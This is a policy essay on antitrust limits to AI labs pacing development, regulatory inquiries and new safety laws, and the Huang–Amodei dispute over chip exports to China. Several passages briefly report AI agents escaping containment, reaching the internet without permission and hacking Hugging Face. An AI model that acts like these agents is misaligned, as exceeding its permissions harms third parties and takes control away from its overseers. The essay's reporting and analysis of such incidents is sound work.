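The other way out of the two-lab problem is for the labs to agree to pace their development, which antitrust law may forbid. The Sherman Act of 1890 bans agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. That ban doesn't apply to a lab that slows down on its own, but a promise between rivals to improve their products more slowly could easily violate it.

On 18 September four paying subscribers to the labs' chatbots sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Musk's SpaceXAI in a federal court in California. They allege that the companies agreed to slow down when Altman, Musk and Demis Hassabis publicly supported Amodei's essay on 12 September, and that subscribers will get less for their money. They object to "collective restraint" but not to a company slowing down by itself, as Huamani (2026) reported in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal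 agreement*.

The suit looks weak on its facts. Public approval of an essay isn't obviously an agreement, and Musk soon said research was unlikely to slow. But a real agreement would carry a serious legal risk, even if the labs made it for safety. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against a society of engineers that had stopped its members from competing on price. The society argued that low bids led to unsafe buildings, but the Court rejected this defence. Companies that lose a private antitrust case must also pay three times the damages.

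This is why Amodei wants the government to issue a "narrow waiver" for some conversations about safety. Altman thinks the labs can begin without one, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026). Huang opposes any waiver. "When you're asking for regulation, don't ask for relief of the current ones," he told Klein, according to CNA.

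He has a point about liability shields, which would reduce *L* and make racing more attractive. An antitrust waiver, by contrast, could help both labs reach the better outcome. It could also let them use safety as cover for a cartel, as Gomez fears, so it would need narrow terms and an official present at their discussions. Without a waiver, the law may deter joint pacing more than it deters carelessness.

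Huang has himself accepted some cooperation under the accord, in which the companies will meet regularly to agree on safety standards. Discussing how to test a model carries much less legal risk than discussing how fast to improve it, so he can support the first kind of discussion and oppose the second. But a strict testing standard will delay some models, so the two may be hard to keep separate.

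### Investigations and lawsuits so far

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces American consumer protection law, subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic in October 2026, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*. Each subpoena runs to more than 50 pages. The FTC wants records of safety incidents, safeguards and marketing, and plans to question senior executives under oath. A month earlier, its chairman, Andrew Ferguson, had suggested that developers should be liable when agents they instruct in cybersecurity tests end up hacking others, according to The News International's *OpenAI, Anthropic subpoenaed by FTC over AI safety incidents and consumer harms*.

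This supports Huang's claim that existing law applies. But the FTC usually can't fine a company for a first unfair or deceptive practice. It first obtains an order governing the company's future conduct and can then seek penalties if the company breaks it. Facebook paid $5 billion in 2019 for breaking a 2012 order, and an AI lab could release several generations of models in those seven years.

Eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI the day before news of the subpoenas, according to Engadget's *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures*. That case is about ChatGPT's effects on young users and has little to do with rogue agents. California's suit of 16 November deals directly with the escapes, so it will be the better test of Huang's view. By early December, no court or regulator was publicly known to have penalised a lab over the hacks.

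Four or five months isn't long for a legal case, so the lack of penalties doesn't prove that the law has failed. But it left labs deciding how fast to go in late 2026 with no precedent for judging the legal consequences of an escape.

### What the new rules add

The laws Huang considers unnecessary mostly apply before anyone sues. New York began registering large developers in November 2026 under its RAISE Act. They must register by 1 January, publish safety frameworks and report serious safety incidents within 72 hours, according to AI Policy Daily's *Huang resigns as Nvidia CEO* (2026). California's SB 53 has imposed similar duties since January 2026, and the EU's AI Act covers the most powerful general-purpose models sold in Europe.

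| Rule | What it adds | Largest penalty | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Published safety frameworks, incident reports within 15 days, protection for whistleblowers | $1 million per violation | Several kinds of incident count only if someone dies or is injured |
| New York's RAISE Act | Registration and incident reports within 72 hours | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | A lab can't report an escape it hasn't noticed |
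| EU AI Act | Duties to test models, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents | 3 per cent of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher | It exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market |
| White House accord | Outside auditors and board committees | None | Companies can ignore it |

A 72-hour rule would have made little difference to the Hugging Face case, because OpenAI disclosed its role within days of noticing something wrong. It might have mattered more for the incidents of May and June, most of which OpenAI found or disclosed only months later. An official who had read in early June that agents were reaching the internet without permission could have asked OpenAI why it was still running the tests.

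None of these laws requires a lab to prove that a model is safe before releasing it. The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in 2025 would have banned the release of any frontier model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. That ban was the closest the act came to making Huang's own "don't ship" rule compulsory, but Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated amendments that removed it.

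The fines are too small to stop a race. In the two-lab example, where one unit is worth $10 billion, New York's fine for a first violation is $1 million, or 0.0001 units. For a lab with $50 billion in revenue, the EU's largest fine would be $1.5 billion, or 0.15 units.

The reports could still matter, because liability works only if victims and prosecutors find out what happened. If disclosure meant that a lab paid after every serious accident instead of half of them, the average payment needed to deter racing would fall from $100 billion to $50 billion. Huang relies on liability, so he has good reason to support disclosure rules. His objection would be stronger against rules on how labs build their models, since legislators could easily get the engineering wrong or write rules that soon go out of date.

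Congress may soon have to decide how far such rules should go. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Lori Trahan, a Democratic congresswoman from Massachusetts, is rewriting the FRONTIER Act so that labs would have to report more incidents and accept audits when AI helps to build its successors. Her version would preempt only state laws weaker than the federal one, so New York could keep any stricter rules. Companies would then still face different requirements in different states, which Huang said in 2025 would bring the industry to a halt.

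## The dispute over selling AI chips to China

A law that slowed American labs wouldn't slow Chinese ones, so anyone who wants to slow AI development has to ask how much of its lead America can safely give up. Amodei wants to protect that lead by keeping advanced chips out of China. Huang wants to sell China good chips, though not the best. He thinks a ban mainly helps Huawei, a Chinese company that makes AI chips.

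### What the controls restrict

The United States has required licences since October 2022 for exports of the most powerful AI chips to China. Under rules from October 2023, officials score a chip by multiplying its speed, in trillions of operations a second, by the number of bits in each number it handles. The main threshold for requiring a licence is 4,800. Nvidia's H200 scores 989 × 16, or about 15,800. Nvidia designed the H20, a weaker chip that scores about 2,400, for China.

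The score ignores memory, which often limits how fast a chip can run a finished model. For every token of an answer, the chip has to fetch the model's parameters. If a model has 100 billion parameters of one byte each, that means moving 100 gigabytes per token, so a chip with a memory speed of 4.8 terabytes a second can produce at most 48 tokens a second for one user. (Serving many users at once raises the total, because they can share each fetch.)

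| Chip | Trillion operations a second, at 16 bits | Score | Memory speed, terabytes a second | Most tokens a second in the example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H20 | 148 | 2,400 | 4.0 | 40 |
| Huawei 910C | about 780 | 12,500 | 3.2 | 32 |
| Nvidia H200 | 989 | 15,800 | 4.8 | 48 |
| Nvidia B200 | about 2,250 | 36,000 | 8.0 | 80 |

The H20 is therefore poor for training but nearly as good as the H200 at producing answers. The Trump administration restricted it as well in April 2025. In Stratechery's *An Interview with Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang About Chip Controls* (2025), Huang complained that Nvidia had written off $5.5 billion of inventory and given up $15 billion in sales. He put the whole Chinese market at about $50 billion a year.

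Other controls make it harder for China to produce its own chips. Only the Dutch company ASML makes the extreme ultraviolet machines that print the finest circuits, and it can't sell them to China. SMIC, China's largest contract chipmaker, has to make AI chips with an older 7-nanometre process, while TSMC, Nvidia's supplier in Taiwan, has reached 3 nanometres. America also restricts sales of the fast memory that AI chips need.

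AI labs use computing power to train models, test research ideas and run the finished product. Running models also matters for security, because with enough chips a government that has a model that can hack could run a million copies of it instead of a thousand. Korea JoongAng Daily's *Congress moves to limit advanced chip exports to China* (2025) reports that six senators from both parties introduced a bill in December 2025 to block exports of stronger chips to China for at least 30 months, and that one of them, Pete Ricketts, attributed America's lead in AI largely to its dominance in computing power.

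### Huang's case for selling

Huang argues that China will build advanced AI whether or not Nvidia sells it chips. He told CSIS that half the world's AI researchers are Chinese and that China published 70 per cent of the previous year's AI patents. In an April 2026 interview on Dwarkesh Patel's podcast, he added that China makes 60 per cent of the world's "mainstream" chips, meaning those that don't need the newest manufacturing processes. He also thinks China's plentiful electricity can make up for weaker chips. His count of researchers overstates China's position, though, since he also says that many of them work in American labs.

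He then argues that a ban gives Huawei a home market without its strongest competitor. Huawei can use the revenue to improve its chips and expand production. Huang told CSIS that China's semiconductor industry was doubling every year while the rest of the world's grew by 20 to 30 per cent, so it wouldn't take long to catch up. At those rates, an industry one-twentieth the size of its rival would catch up in about six and a half years. But Patel told him that Nvidia had been doubling its revenue and more than tripling the computing power it supplied each year, and Huang didn't dispute it. At those rates, Huawei would fall further behind Nvidia if it only doubled its output each year.

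Huang told Stratechery that more users attract more developers, whose software makes the platform better and attracts more users. If Chinese developers have to write for Huawei's machines, their open-weight models may run best on them. Countries in Africa, the Middle East and South-East Asia that want those models would then have a reason to buy the machines too. Huang thinks America can prevent this only by competing in China.

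In his prepared remarks to Congress on 1 December 2026, published as *‘I take full responsibility’*, Huang compared the danger to 5G, the mobile network technology in which Huawei leads. He said America couldn't repeat the mistake of ceding that kind of infrastructure. The comparison is weak because America had lost most of its network equipment industry long before it restricted Huawei in 2019. Lucent, the best-known American maker, merged with a French company in 2006. The history of 5G shows that established suppliers are hard to displace, but it isn't evidence that export controls create them.

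Huang also told Congress that when American technology is the world standard, Washington has more say over who gets the most advanced version. That may be true, but that control also gives China a reason not to depend on American technology. In July 2025 Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, said on television that America wanted Chinese developers "addicted" to its technology. Later that month Chinese regulators summoned Nvidia to explain whether its H20 chips contained back doors, which Nvidia denied.

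Huang accepts some limits on chip sales to China. "National security must set the boundaries," he said on 1 December, and he wanted America to have the most advanced chips first and in the greatest numbers. A year earlier he had told reporters that Nvidia couldn't "degrade" the chips it sold to China because the Chinese wouldn't accept them, according to AP's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang Visits Republicans* (2025). His policy therefore depends on an older chip that Washington will allow Nvidia to sell and China will still want.

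Two days after the House session, Huang gave the Senate a shorter text, *Statement of Jensen Huang* (2026). It repeats his principles about American technology but leaves out Huawei and 5G. Most of it is about smuggling and compliance, so he probably left those two topics out to focus on what the senators were investigating.

### Amodei's case for withholding chips

Amodei set out his argument in a January 2025 essay, *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*. DeepSeek, a Chinese lab, had just released a model that came close to the best American ones at a much lower reported cost, and many people took this as proof that the controls had failed.

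Amodei disagreed. He estimated that better methods cut the cost of reaching a given level of ability each year to about a quarter of what it was the year before, so he expected somebody to match last year's models cheaply. Labs usually spend the savings on training a smarter model, so computing power stays scarce however efficient the methods become. DeepSeek reportedly had about 50,000 Nvidia Hopper chips, the generation that includes the H200 and H20. Amodei thought that building AI better than almost all people at almost everything would take millions of chips, and he expected such AI in 2026 or 2027.

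He saw two possible outcomes. If China could get millions of chips, both countries would have such AI, and China might put more of its talent and money into military uses. If China couldn't, only America and its allies would have it for a while, and they might use it to build still better AI and turn a temporary lead into a "durable advantage". He thought enforcement was feasible because smugglers may be able to hide tens of thousands of chips but would struggle to hide millions.

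At Davos in January 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, connected the export controls with safety. He said that if America didn't sell China the chips, the contest would be between him and Demis Hassabis rather than between America and China, and he was confident the two of them could work something out. In an interview there, he called selling the chips "crazy" and compared it to selling nuclear weapons to North Korea and boasting that Boeing had made the casings.

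Amodei's own figures imply that the controls would delay China rather than stop it. If costs fall to a quarter each year, a lab with a tenth of the computing power can match today's best model in about 20 months. The delay could still be very valuable if it lasts long enough for labs to learn to control the technology and they use the time to do so. In his 2025 essay, Amodei wrote more about winning than about slowing down. His September 2026 proposals, which combine pacing with export controls, address this better.

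Amodei also has a commercial interest in the dispute. Chinese labs give away models that compete with Anthropic's, and Anthropic had less to lose from a quarrel with Nvidia because it depended on the company less than most labs did.

### The quarrel over smuggling

Nvidia and Anthropic first argued openly about China in the spring of 2025. On 30 April Anthropic published a post in favour of tighter export controls and more money to enforce them. It said that smugglers had hidden chips in false pregnancy bumps and packed them alongside live lobsters. Nvidia replied that American firms should innovate rather than "tell tall tales" about people smuggling large, heavy and delicate equipment in these ways.

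Both smuggling incidents that Anthropic cited were real. In 2022, Chinese customs officers caught a woman with about 200 processors hidden in a fake pregnancy bump, and in 2023, officers in Hong Kong found 70 graphics cards in a shipment of lobsters. But the examples were more vivid than important, because neither haul would have been much use for training a frontier model.

That May, Huang said there was no evidence of anyone diverting AI chips. In December, he joked at CSIS about the reports, describing an AI GPU as a two-ton, $3 million machine and saying he would love to see somebody smuggle one. He was describing a complete rack, but the H100 and H200 also come in eight-GPU servers, which weigh about 130 kilograms and fit easily on a pallet.

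Later evidence supported Anthropic. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington research institute, estimated in June 2025 that smugglers had moved between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips to China in 2024, with a central estimate of 140,000. Days after Huang's joke, the Justice Department announced a case involving at least $160 million of H100s and H200s.

By June 2026 Huang was telling shareholders that data centres full of smuggled chips were unworkable (Stan, 2026, *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang says smuggled data centres are a dead end*). This claim doesn't rule out smuggling. The Democratic congressman Gregory Meeks said in WXXI News' *Lawmakers describe 'willful blindness' by Nvidia's Huang about national security* (2026) that Huang had conceded under oath in December that people had diverted some American AI chips to China, though not specifically Nvidia's. The session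 was private, so this rests on Meeks's account. But in his Senate statement Huang wrote that he had "come to recognize that no company alone can stop smuggling". He still maintained that Nvidia had never sold restricted chips to a customer it believed was diverting them.

### Huang's debate with Dwarkesh Patel

Most of Huang's interviewers had not challenged his argument, but Patel, who said he was playing devil's advocate, argued with him about it for more than half an hour.

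Patel began with Mythos Preview, a model Anthropic had just announced but not released to the public because it was so good at finding security flaws. Anthropic let American companies use it first to repair their software. Patel asked whether a Chinese lab with enough chips to build such a model would threaten American security.

Huang replied that Anthropic had trained Mythos on a "fairly mundane" amount and type of computing, and that China has plenty of it. Mowshowitz reports in *On Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast With Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang* that Peter Wildeford called this plainly false and said Anthropic had used Amazon's Trainium chips. If Wildeford is right about the chips, Huang has a point about their type, since Amazon's Trainium2 is rated for fewer operations per second than Huawei's 910C. The number of chips matters more than the type, but neither man showed how many Anthropic had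 used.

Patel then cited estimates that China could produce only a tenth as much computing power as America. Huang answered that AI computing is easy to divide among many chips, so China could use four or ten times as many weaker ones and run them on its spare electricity. Huawei has shown that this approach can work. Its CloudMatrix system joins 384 of its chips and does about 1.7 times as many operations a second as a rack of 72 Nvidia Blackwell chips, according to SemiAnalysis, but uses nearly four times as much power.

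However, the answer holds only if China can make enough chips. When Patel asked how many Huawei had shipped, Huang said "millions", which he called far more than Anthropic had. Bloomberg had reported that Huawei planned to make about 600,000 of its 910C chips in 2026, and Amazon had expected Anthropic to be using a million Trainium2 chips by the end of 2025. Huang also said Huawei had just had the best year in its history, but its 2025 revenue of about 880 billion yuan was slightly below the 891 billion of 2020. The years in between support both sides, because revenue fell by 29 per cent in 2021 after America cut Huawei off from advanced chips, but Huawei then recovered, partly by using Chinese ones.

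His point about electricity also supports the case against selling chips to China. If China has empty data centres with power, as he told Patel, it lacks only chips and could immediately use any that Nvidia sold it. Wildeford and several others made this objection after the interview.

Patel noticed that Huang seemed to contradict himself by saying both that Nvidia's chips were so much better that China would choose them and that China would do the same things without them. Huang replied that people without a better choice take the only one they have. The two claims are compatible if Nvidia's advantage lies mainly in convenient software. But when Patel pressed him on computing power, Huang said, "And of course we're going to send them compute. So what?"

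Huang never fully answered this part of the argument. Patel claimed that any extra computing power helps China, with no threshold it has to cross first. Suppose America has 100 units of computing power and China has 10. If America sells China 5 of its units, America loses 5 per cent and China gains 50 per cent, and America's advantage falls from 10 to 1 to about 6 to 1. Each sale matters more to China if the American lead is bigger. Huang said in the same interview that America had 100 times as much computing power as anywhere else, in which case China would start with 1 unit and the same sale would give it six times as much.

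Patel asked Huang directly to acknowledge this potential downside, and Huang responded by describing the downside of not selling. When Patel asked what would happen if Chinese labs used Nvidia chips to find America's security flaws first, Huang said that would not be good and added, "So let's not let it happen." He called a comparison with enriched uranium "lousy" and gave one reason, that China can make the chips itself.

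Huang argued more convincingly that developers would stay with Nvidia. Patel pointed out that Tesla and Apple had sold excellent products in China without preventing Chinese rivals from catching up. Huang said a chip is harder to replace than a car because so much software depends on it, and gave Intel's x86 and Arm's processor designs as examples. Patel replied that Anthropic already runs its models on three kinds of chip. Huang said this takes a lot of work, and he is probably right that a small company in a poorer country would rather have a model that works straight away.

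He also had a good answer when Patel doubted that Huawei's 7-nanometre chips could compete abroad with Nvidia's newer ones. By Huang's figures, Nvidia's Blackwell chips perform up to 50 times as well as its Hopper chips, but better transistors account for only about a 75 per cent improvement. Most of the gain came from design and software, which China can also improve, though Nvidia will keep improving too.

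Most of the commentators Mowshowitz quoted thought Huang lost the argument. Alec Stapp, who runs a think tank, said that citing China's 60 per cent share of chips was misleading because what matters is how many operations the chips can do. Wildeford thought Huang's strongest point was about software, but said the world already depends on Nvidia's software without sales to China. Mowshowitz, who disclosed that he owns Nvidia shares, concluded that Huang cared only about selling chips. Mowshowitz's economic objection is more useful than this reading of Huang's motives. He argued that Nvidia and Huawei can both sell every chip they make, so a sale to China only moves a chip there from somewhere else.

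If American companies lack the electricity to install all the chips they want, Nvidia might be able to supply China without depriving them, but China would still gain the computing power.

Dean Ball, who had worked on AI policy in the Trump White House, said it was a shame that Huang had mostly failed, because young policy researchers could hardly question export controls and be taken seriously. One reader of Mowshowitz suggested an argument Huang hadn't made, that China would have more to lose by invading Taiwan if it relied on Taiwanese chips. This argument deserves more attention than it got, though Chinese leaders might want Taiwan for reasons unrelated to chips.

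### What has happened to Chinese chips and models

The available estimates of Huawei's output don't support Huang's claim that China has plenty of chips. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, who favours the controls, calculated in December 2025 that Huawei would produce about 5 per cent as much total computing power as Nvidia that year, 4 per cent in 2026 and 2 per cent in 2027. An American official told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei could make no more than 200,000 advanced AI chips that year. These are outsiders' estimates, and China could exceed them. Investors are optimistic. Shares in the Chinese chip designer Moore Threads rose about fivefold on their first day of trading, Korea JoongAng Daily reported.

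Chinese developers also say they are short of computing power. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that his problem was the ban on advanced chips, never money. Its researchers wrote in December 2025 that their latest model knew less about the world than the leading closed models because they had used less computing power to train it. In January 2026 Justin Lin, who then led Alibaba's Qwen models, said that serving customers took up most of his team's computing power, while OpenAI could devote huge amounts to research. These people have little reason to exaggerate, since the admission makes their own products look worse.

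DeepSeek's release of its V4 model, later in the month of the Patel interview, gave each side some evidence. The lab designed the model to run on Huawei's chips as well as Nvidia's, as Huang had feared. But it said that a shortage of high-end computing limited how many people could use the larger version, and that it expected to cut the price once Huawei shipped its next systems in volume.

Chinese models trail by less than one would expect from the chip figures. The research group Epoch AI estimated in January 2026 that the average gap since 2023 had been seven months, close to Huang's figure of six. A tenfold shortage of computing power would imply a gap of about 20 months under Amodei's rule for falling costs. Chinese labs may make up the difference by learning from published research, training on the answers of American models, or renting chips abroad. Senator Tim Scott cited reports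 that Chinese developers remotely use American chips in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*).

A seven-month lead also wouldn't give Amodei much room for a slowdown. American labs would lose all of it if they slowed down for a year while Chinese labs continued. He would need tighter controls, an agreement with China, or a shorter slowdown.

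Legal sales of the H200 have been too small to test Huang's theory. After Trump agreed to allow them in return for a 25 per cent levy, Nvidia said in February 2026 that it had licences for small amounts but no revenue from them yet. HeadTopics' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang urges Congress to allow some chip sales* (2026) reports that Nvidia said in an August filing that the Chinese government had restricted such sales. By December, the article adds, Nvidia had stopped shipping the H200 to China. Hendrix records that Senator Elizabeth Warren accused Nvidia at the December hearing of selling nearly a million advanced chips to China. She did not say over what period, and lawful sales of the weaker H20 may account for most of that number.

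Beijing's restrictions are a serious problem for Huang's argument. He wants Washington to let Nvidia compete, but China can protect Huawei whatever Washington does. Mowshowitz predicted in April that China would step in if Nvidia's sales ever threatened Huawei.

### Cooperation with China on safety

Huang thinks AI safety requires better relations with China. He told Patel that "victimizing" the Chinese and making them enemies was unlikely to create a safe world. He wants American and Chinese researchers to talk to each other, and both countries to agree on which uses of AI to rule out. He also argued that defending against AI attacks depends on open-weight models, many of which come from China.

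Mowshowitz supports talks but thinks it naive to rely on them to prevent cyberattacks. China could promise not to use AI for hacking, but nobody would have a good way to check. North Korea could also download an open-weight Chinese model without having promised anything. In 2015 Barack Obama and Xi Jinping agreed not to steal commercial secrets by hacking. Security firms saw fewer Chinese attacks for a while, but by 2018 American officials were accusing China of breaking the agreement.

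Amodei also wants agreements with China, so he and Huang disagree mainly about whether selling chips makes such agreements easier to reach. Huang may be right that export controls worsen relations. But if the two countries ever agree to limit AI development, they will probably have to count chips, because large data centres are much easier to detect than software. Unrestricted sales and a large Chinese chip industry that outsiders can't inspect would both make chips harder to count.

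### Findings that would favour each side

The best test of Huang's theory is whether Huawei grows because Nvidia is absent. If Huawei sells every chip it can make even when Nvidia competes in China, its sales don't depend on the ban. The evidence would favour Huang if Huawei lost orders each time Nvidia returned and expanded its factories faster each time Nvidia left. Large exports of Huawei systems would also support his theory, especially if buyers said they chose them to run Chinese models. A few foreign trials wouldn't be enough, since Huawei might subsidise them.

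If Amodei is right, Chinese labs will fall further behind as the gap in computing power grows, and will catch up if they get more chips. If Huawei's share shrinks as McGuire expects but Chinese models stay about seven months behind, the controls are gaining America less time than Amodei hopes. A longer lead would help America win the race, but it would support Amodei's case for safety only if American labs used some of the time to test and repair their models, rather than all of it to release stronger ones sooner.

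The two men are also thinking about different periods. Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser on AI, observed that people who expected the labs to reach human-level AI within a few years sided with Patel, while those who didn't were more sympathetic to Huang. If the next two or three years are decisive, Huawei's position in 2035 hardly matters. But if AI spreads over decades, as electricity did, a Chinese chip industry with customers worldwide could harm America more than an early lead would help it.

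## How far Huang's views have moved governments and the industry

The US government has often done what Huang wanted, especially on chip sales to China, but that doesn't prove he persuaded anyone. A decision should count as his influence only if it changed after he intervened, the officials responsible repeat his reasons, and no other explanation fits better. By this test, the evidence for his influence is fairly strong on chip sales. It is weak on AI safety, where Trump seems to have agreed with him already and other governments mostly didn't follow his views.

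### His access to Trump

Huang's friendship with Trump began in 2025 with a dinner at Mar-a-Lago, Trump's club in Florida, according to *Jensen Huang on his relationship with Trump* (Boak, 2026). Huang said Trump "calls me in the middle of the night" to talk about jobs, industry or national security. In 2026, Trump had Air Force One stop in Alaska to pick up Huang on the way to a state visit to China. Huang also joined the president's council of science and technology advisers that year, according to *NVIDIA CEO Jensen Huang Resigns; Stock Down 10%* (RTTNews, 2026).

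Few of the people Huang argues with have comparable access to Trump. But Trump disliked AI regulation before he and Huang became friends. The 2024 Republican platform promised to repeal Joe Biden's executive order on AI safety, and Trump revoked it on his first day back in office, in January 2025.

Trump's call to Huang at the All-In Summit on 14 September 2026 is also weak evidence of influence, because Trump had already stated his view. Earlier that day, he had responded to Amodei's essay by posting that AI taking over the world was a hoax, according to International Business Times' *Trump Crashes Jensen Huang's Stage Talk*. On the call, he spoke over a speakerphone for about five minutes, repeated the claim, compared data centres to oil and promised Huang his full support.

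Huang could have suggested the idea in an earlier private conversation. That would be hard to check because, according to WXXI News, he told House members that he had regularly deleted his messages, including those with Trump.

Trump and Huang also gave different reasons. Trump said that people warning about AI were playing into the hands of China and of political opponents. Huang said that predictions of catastrophe weren't grounded in science, but he praised the "great courage" of Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had resigned from Anthropic with a warning that AI could kill everyone (Scribner, 2026, *Trump and Jensen Huang unite against AI doomers in surprise on-stage call*). Their reasons overlap on China, because Huang has argued since at least 2025 that a frightened America will fall behind. But many people in Washington say the same, so Trump may not have got the argument from him.

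Huang didn't correct Trump. He said Trump had seen through the complexities of the issue, according to Hindustan Times' *Nvidia CEO takes call from Trump on stage*. Even if Huang didn't cause Trump's view, he may have made it somewhat more credible to the public.

Trump has also acted against the spirit of Huang's advice. By June 2026 his administration had put export controls on Anthropic's latest models, and he had signed an order for the government to screen new models before release if companies volunteered them. Huang told Boak that officials should be "very specific about the risk" before they set such controls. Two weeks after the hoax call, Trump signed the White House accord, which calls for labs to have outside auditors. This suggests Huang has not persuaded him that catastrophic risk is science fiction.

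### The decisions to allow H20 and H200 sales

Chip exports are a better test because Trump reversed himself.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| April 2025 | The administration restricts sales of the H20 to China |
| 10 July 2025 | Huang meets Trump |
| 14 July 2025 | Nvidia announces that the government has promised it H20 licences |
| August 2025 | Huang meets Trump again, the Commerce Department starts to issue licences, and the government asks for 15 per cent of the sales |
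| 3 December 2025 | Huang discusses export controls with Trump and meets Republican senators |
| 8 December 2025 | Trump says Nvidia may sell the H200 to "approved customers" in China, with 25 per cent going to the government |

Windows Central pointed out that the dinner at Mar-a-Lago took place just before the April restriction and didn't prevent it. Huang then spent months lobbying politicians across Washington, Deccan Herald reported, and the reversal came days after he met Trump. According to StratNews Global's *US Clears Nvidia Chip Exports To China After CEO Meets Trump*, the licences promised in July began to arrive only after Huang and Trump met in August. Trump told reporters that he had asked for 20 per cent of the H20 sales and that Huang had talked him down to 15.

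Officials also repeated Huang's reasons. Lutnick made a cruder version of Huang's argument about software when he talked about getting Chinese developers "addicted" to American technology. David Sacks, then Trump's AI adviser, said America shouldn't hand Huawei the whole Chinese market.

But a trade deal with China is a good alternative explanation for why Washington lifted its ban on H20 sales. TRT Global's *Nvidia reia vânzarea cipurilor H20 către China* reports that in June 2025 the two countries agreed on a framework under which America would relax limits on technology exports and China would relax its limits on rare earths. Lutnick said the H20 was part of that bargain. Other technology leaders were also lobbying against the restrictions, Fortune (2025) reported. Huang played down his own part when he spoke in Beijing that July, according to AP News' *Nvidia CEO downplays role in lifting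 US ban on chip sales* (2025), though it would have been tactless to take the credit from Trump.

Both explanations are probably partly right. The United States needed a concession to offer in the trade talks, and Huang had spent months telling officials that this one would do the country little harm.

The evidence of Huang's influence is similar for the H200. Han, in the South China Morning Post, called Trump's announcement that Nvidia could sell the chip to China the company's "latest lobbying win". Trump made the announcement five days after he and Huang discussed export controls. But Bloomberg Government's *Nvidia’s Huang Unsure Whether China Would Accept H200 Chips* (2025) shows that officials had been considering the question before that meeting. Trump had also agreed a trade truce with Xi Jinping only weeks earlier. Trump publicly cited jobs, manufacturing and money for taxpayers,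 according to TRT World's *Trump says US will allow Nvidia H200 AI chip shipments to China* (2025). He didn't mention Huawei or technical standards in those remarks, although Albergotti (2025), in *Trump says Nvidia can sell powerful H200 AI chips to China*, described the effect in terms close to Huang's.

Money is another possible explanation. Nvidia gave $25 million towards Trump's White House ballroom, and the Democratic congressman Ro Khanna says it did so while the administration was reviewing its chip export policy, according to Infokava's *Nvidia's Jensen Huang testifies for nearly 12 hours*. Khanna also said Huang denied any connection between the two. If the gift did matter, it would show that Nvidia had influence, but not that Huang's arguments had persuaded anyone.

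Huang's clearest success may have been in Congress. The GAIN AI Act would have made chipmakers offer scarce chips to American buyers before selling them to China. The Senate included it in its version of the annual defence bill in October 2025, and Amazon and Microsoft, two of Nvidia's biggest customers, supported it. Huang opposed it publicly, and the final bill left it out. Senator Elizabeth Warren told the December 2026 hearing that Huang had "lobbied hard to kill those provisions and he won", according to the transcript published by Hendrix. The White House also opposed the measure, so Huang wasn't solely responsible for its defeat.

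Huang hasn't got everything he wants. Sales of Blackwell chips to China are still banned, and Republican congressman Brian Mast said Huang was forthright in December that Nvidia should be allowed to sell them there. Huang changed American policy on the H200, or helped to, but he couldn't change China's, and little trade followed. Colette Kress, Nvidia's chief financial officer, said on 17 November 2026 that the company had stopped shipping its licensed H200s to China, according to The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia Reinstates Jensen Huang as CEO After Board Vote* (2026).

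### Laws and inquiries that went ahead

Huang warned on 3 December 2025 that state-by-state regulation would bring the AI industry to a halt. Eight days later, Trump signed an executive order directing the government to challenge state AI laws. A draft of the order had leaked in November, so Trump's staff had written most of it before Huang spoke, and the timing is weak evidence that he influenced it.

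The order also didn't stop the states. New York settled the final text of its RAISE Act in 2026 and began registering developers that November. In Europe, the Commission gained the power to fine makers of general-purpose AI models on 2 August 2026, the date the EU's AI Act had set two years earlier. Huang campaigned hardest against "doomer" warnings that summer, with no visible effect on either law.

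The FTC's inquiry into OpenAI and Anthropic fits Huang's view of the law, but it is not evidence that officials listened to him. He told Klein that governments should apply the laws they already have, and the FTC is doing that. However, the attack on Hugging Face gave the agency an obvious reason to act without his advice.

The pauses at the labs aren't clear defeats for Huang either. OpenAI paused its model training after the Hugging Face breach, and Huang said in September that "pausing, pacing, those are all voluntary things they could do", according to Business Standard's *I'm telling you, it's a hoax*. A lab that stops because it has lost control of its agents is acting in line with his advice, although OpenAI stopped before he gave it. He opposes a slowdown across the industry, so the better evidence against his influence is that Altman and Musk publicly sided with Amodei two days before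 Trump's call.

### Whether the industry talks like Huang

Huang's vocabulary has spread furthest among companies that sell Nvidia's products. Dell has marketed an "AI Factory" with Nvidia since 2024, and Cisco followed with its own in 2025. Larry Fink of BlackRock also treated AI as infrastructure when he interviewed Huang at Davos. All three companies make money if customers think of AI as something to build. The European Commission calls its AI supercomputing centres "AI factories" too, though it may not have taken the name from Huang.

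Huang's language about catastrophe has spread much less. Zuckerberg agrees with him about pacing and Delangue largely agrees about extinction, but both seem to have formed their opinions independently. Amodei sounded more like Huang on jobs in May 2026, but only for about a month.

Huang didn't reassure investors either. Nvidia's shares fell 3.4 per cent on the day of Trump's call, according to Hindustan Times, as technology stocks dropped on fears that AI spending might slow. Huang and Trump had both told the public that there was nothing to fear, but shareholders evidently still thought a slowdown was possible. One day's trading is weak evidence, but the shares probably wouldn't have fallen if Huang's opinion had settled the matter.

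Nvidia, meanwhile, moved some way towards the people Huang criticises. The summer's incidents had more effect on its products than Huang's speeches had on what the labs say. Nvidia released safety software for agents on 28 September, which it would have had little reason to build if it thought the warnings were pure fiction. Huang was still pressing for stronger containment in London in October.

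### How to weigh an interested speaker

Senator John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, skipped Huang's meeting with senators in December 2025 because he didn't consider Huang an "objective, credible source" on chip sales to China, AP reported. Kennedy thought Huang was too rich and wanted more money.

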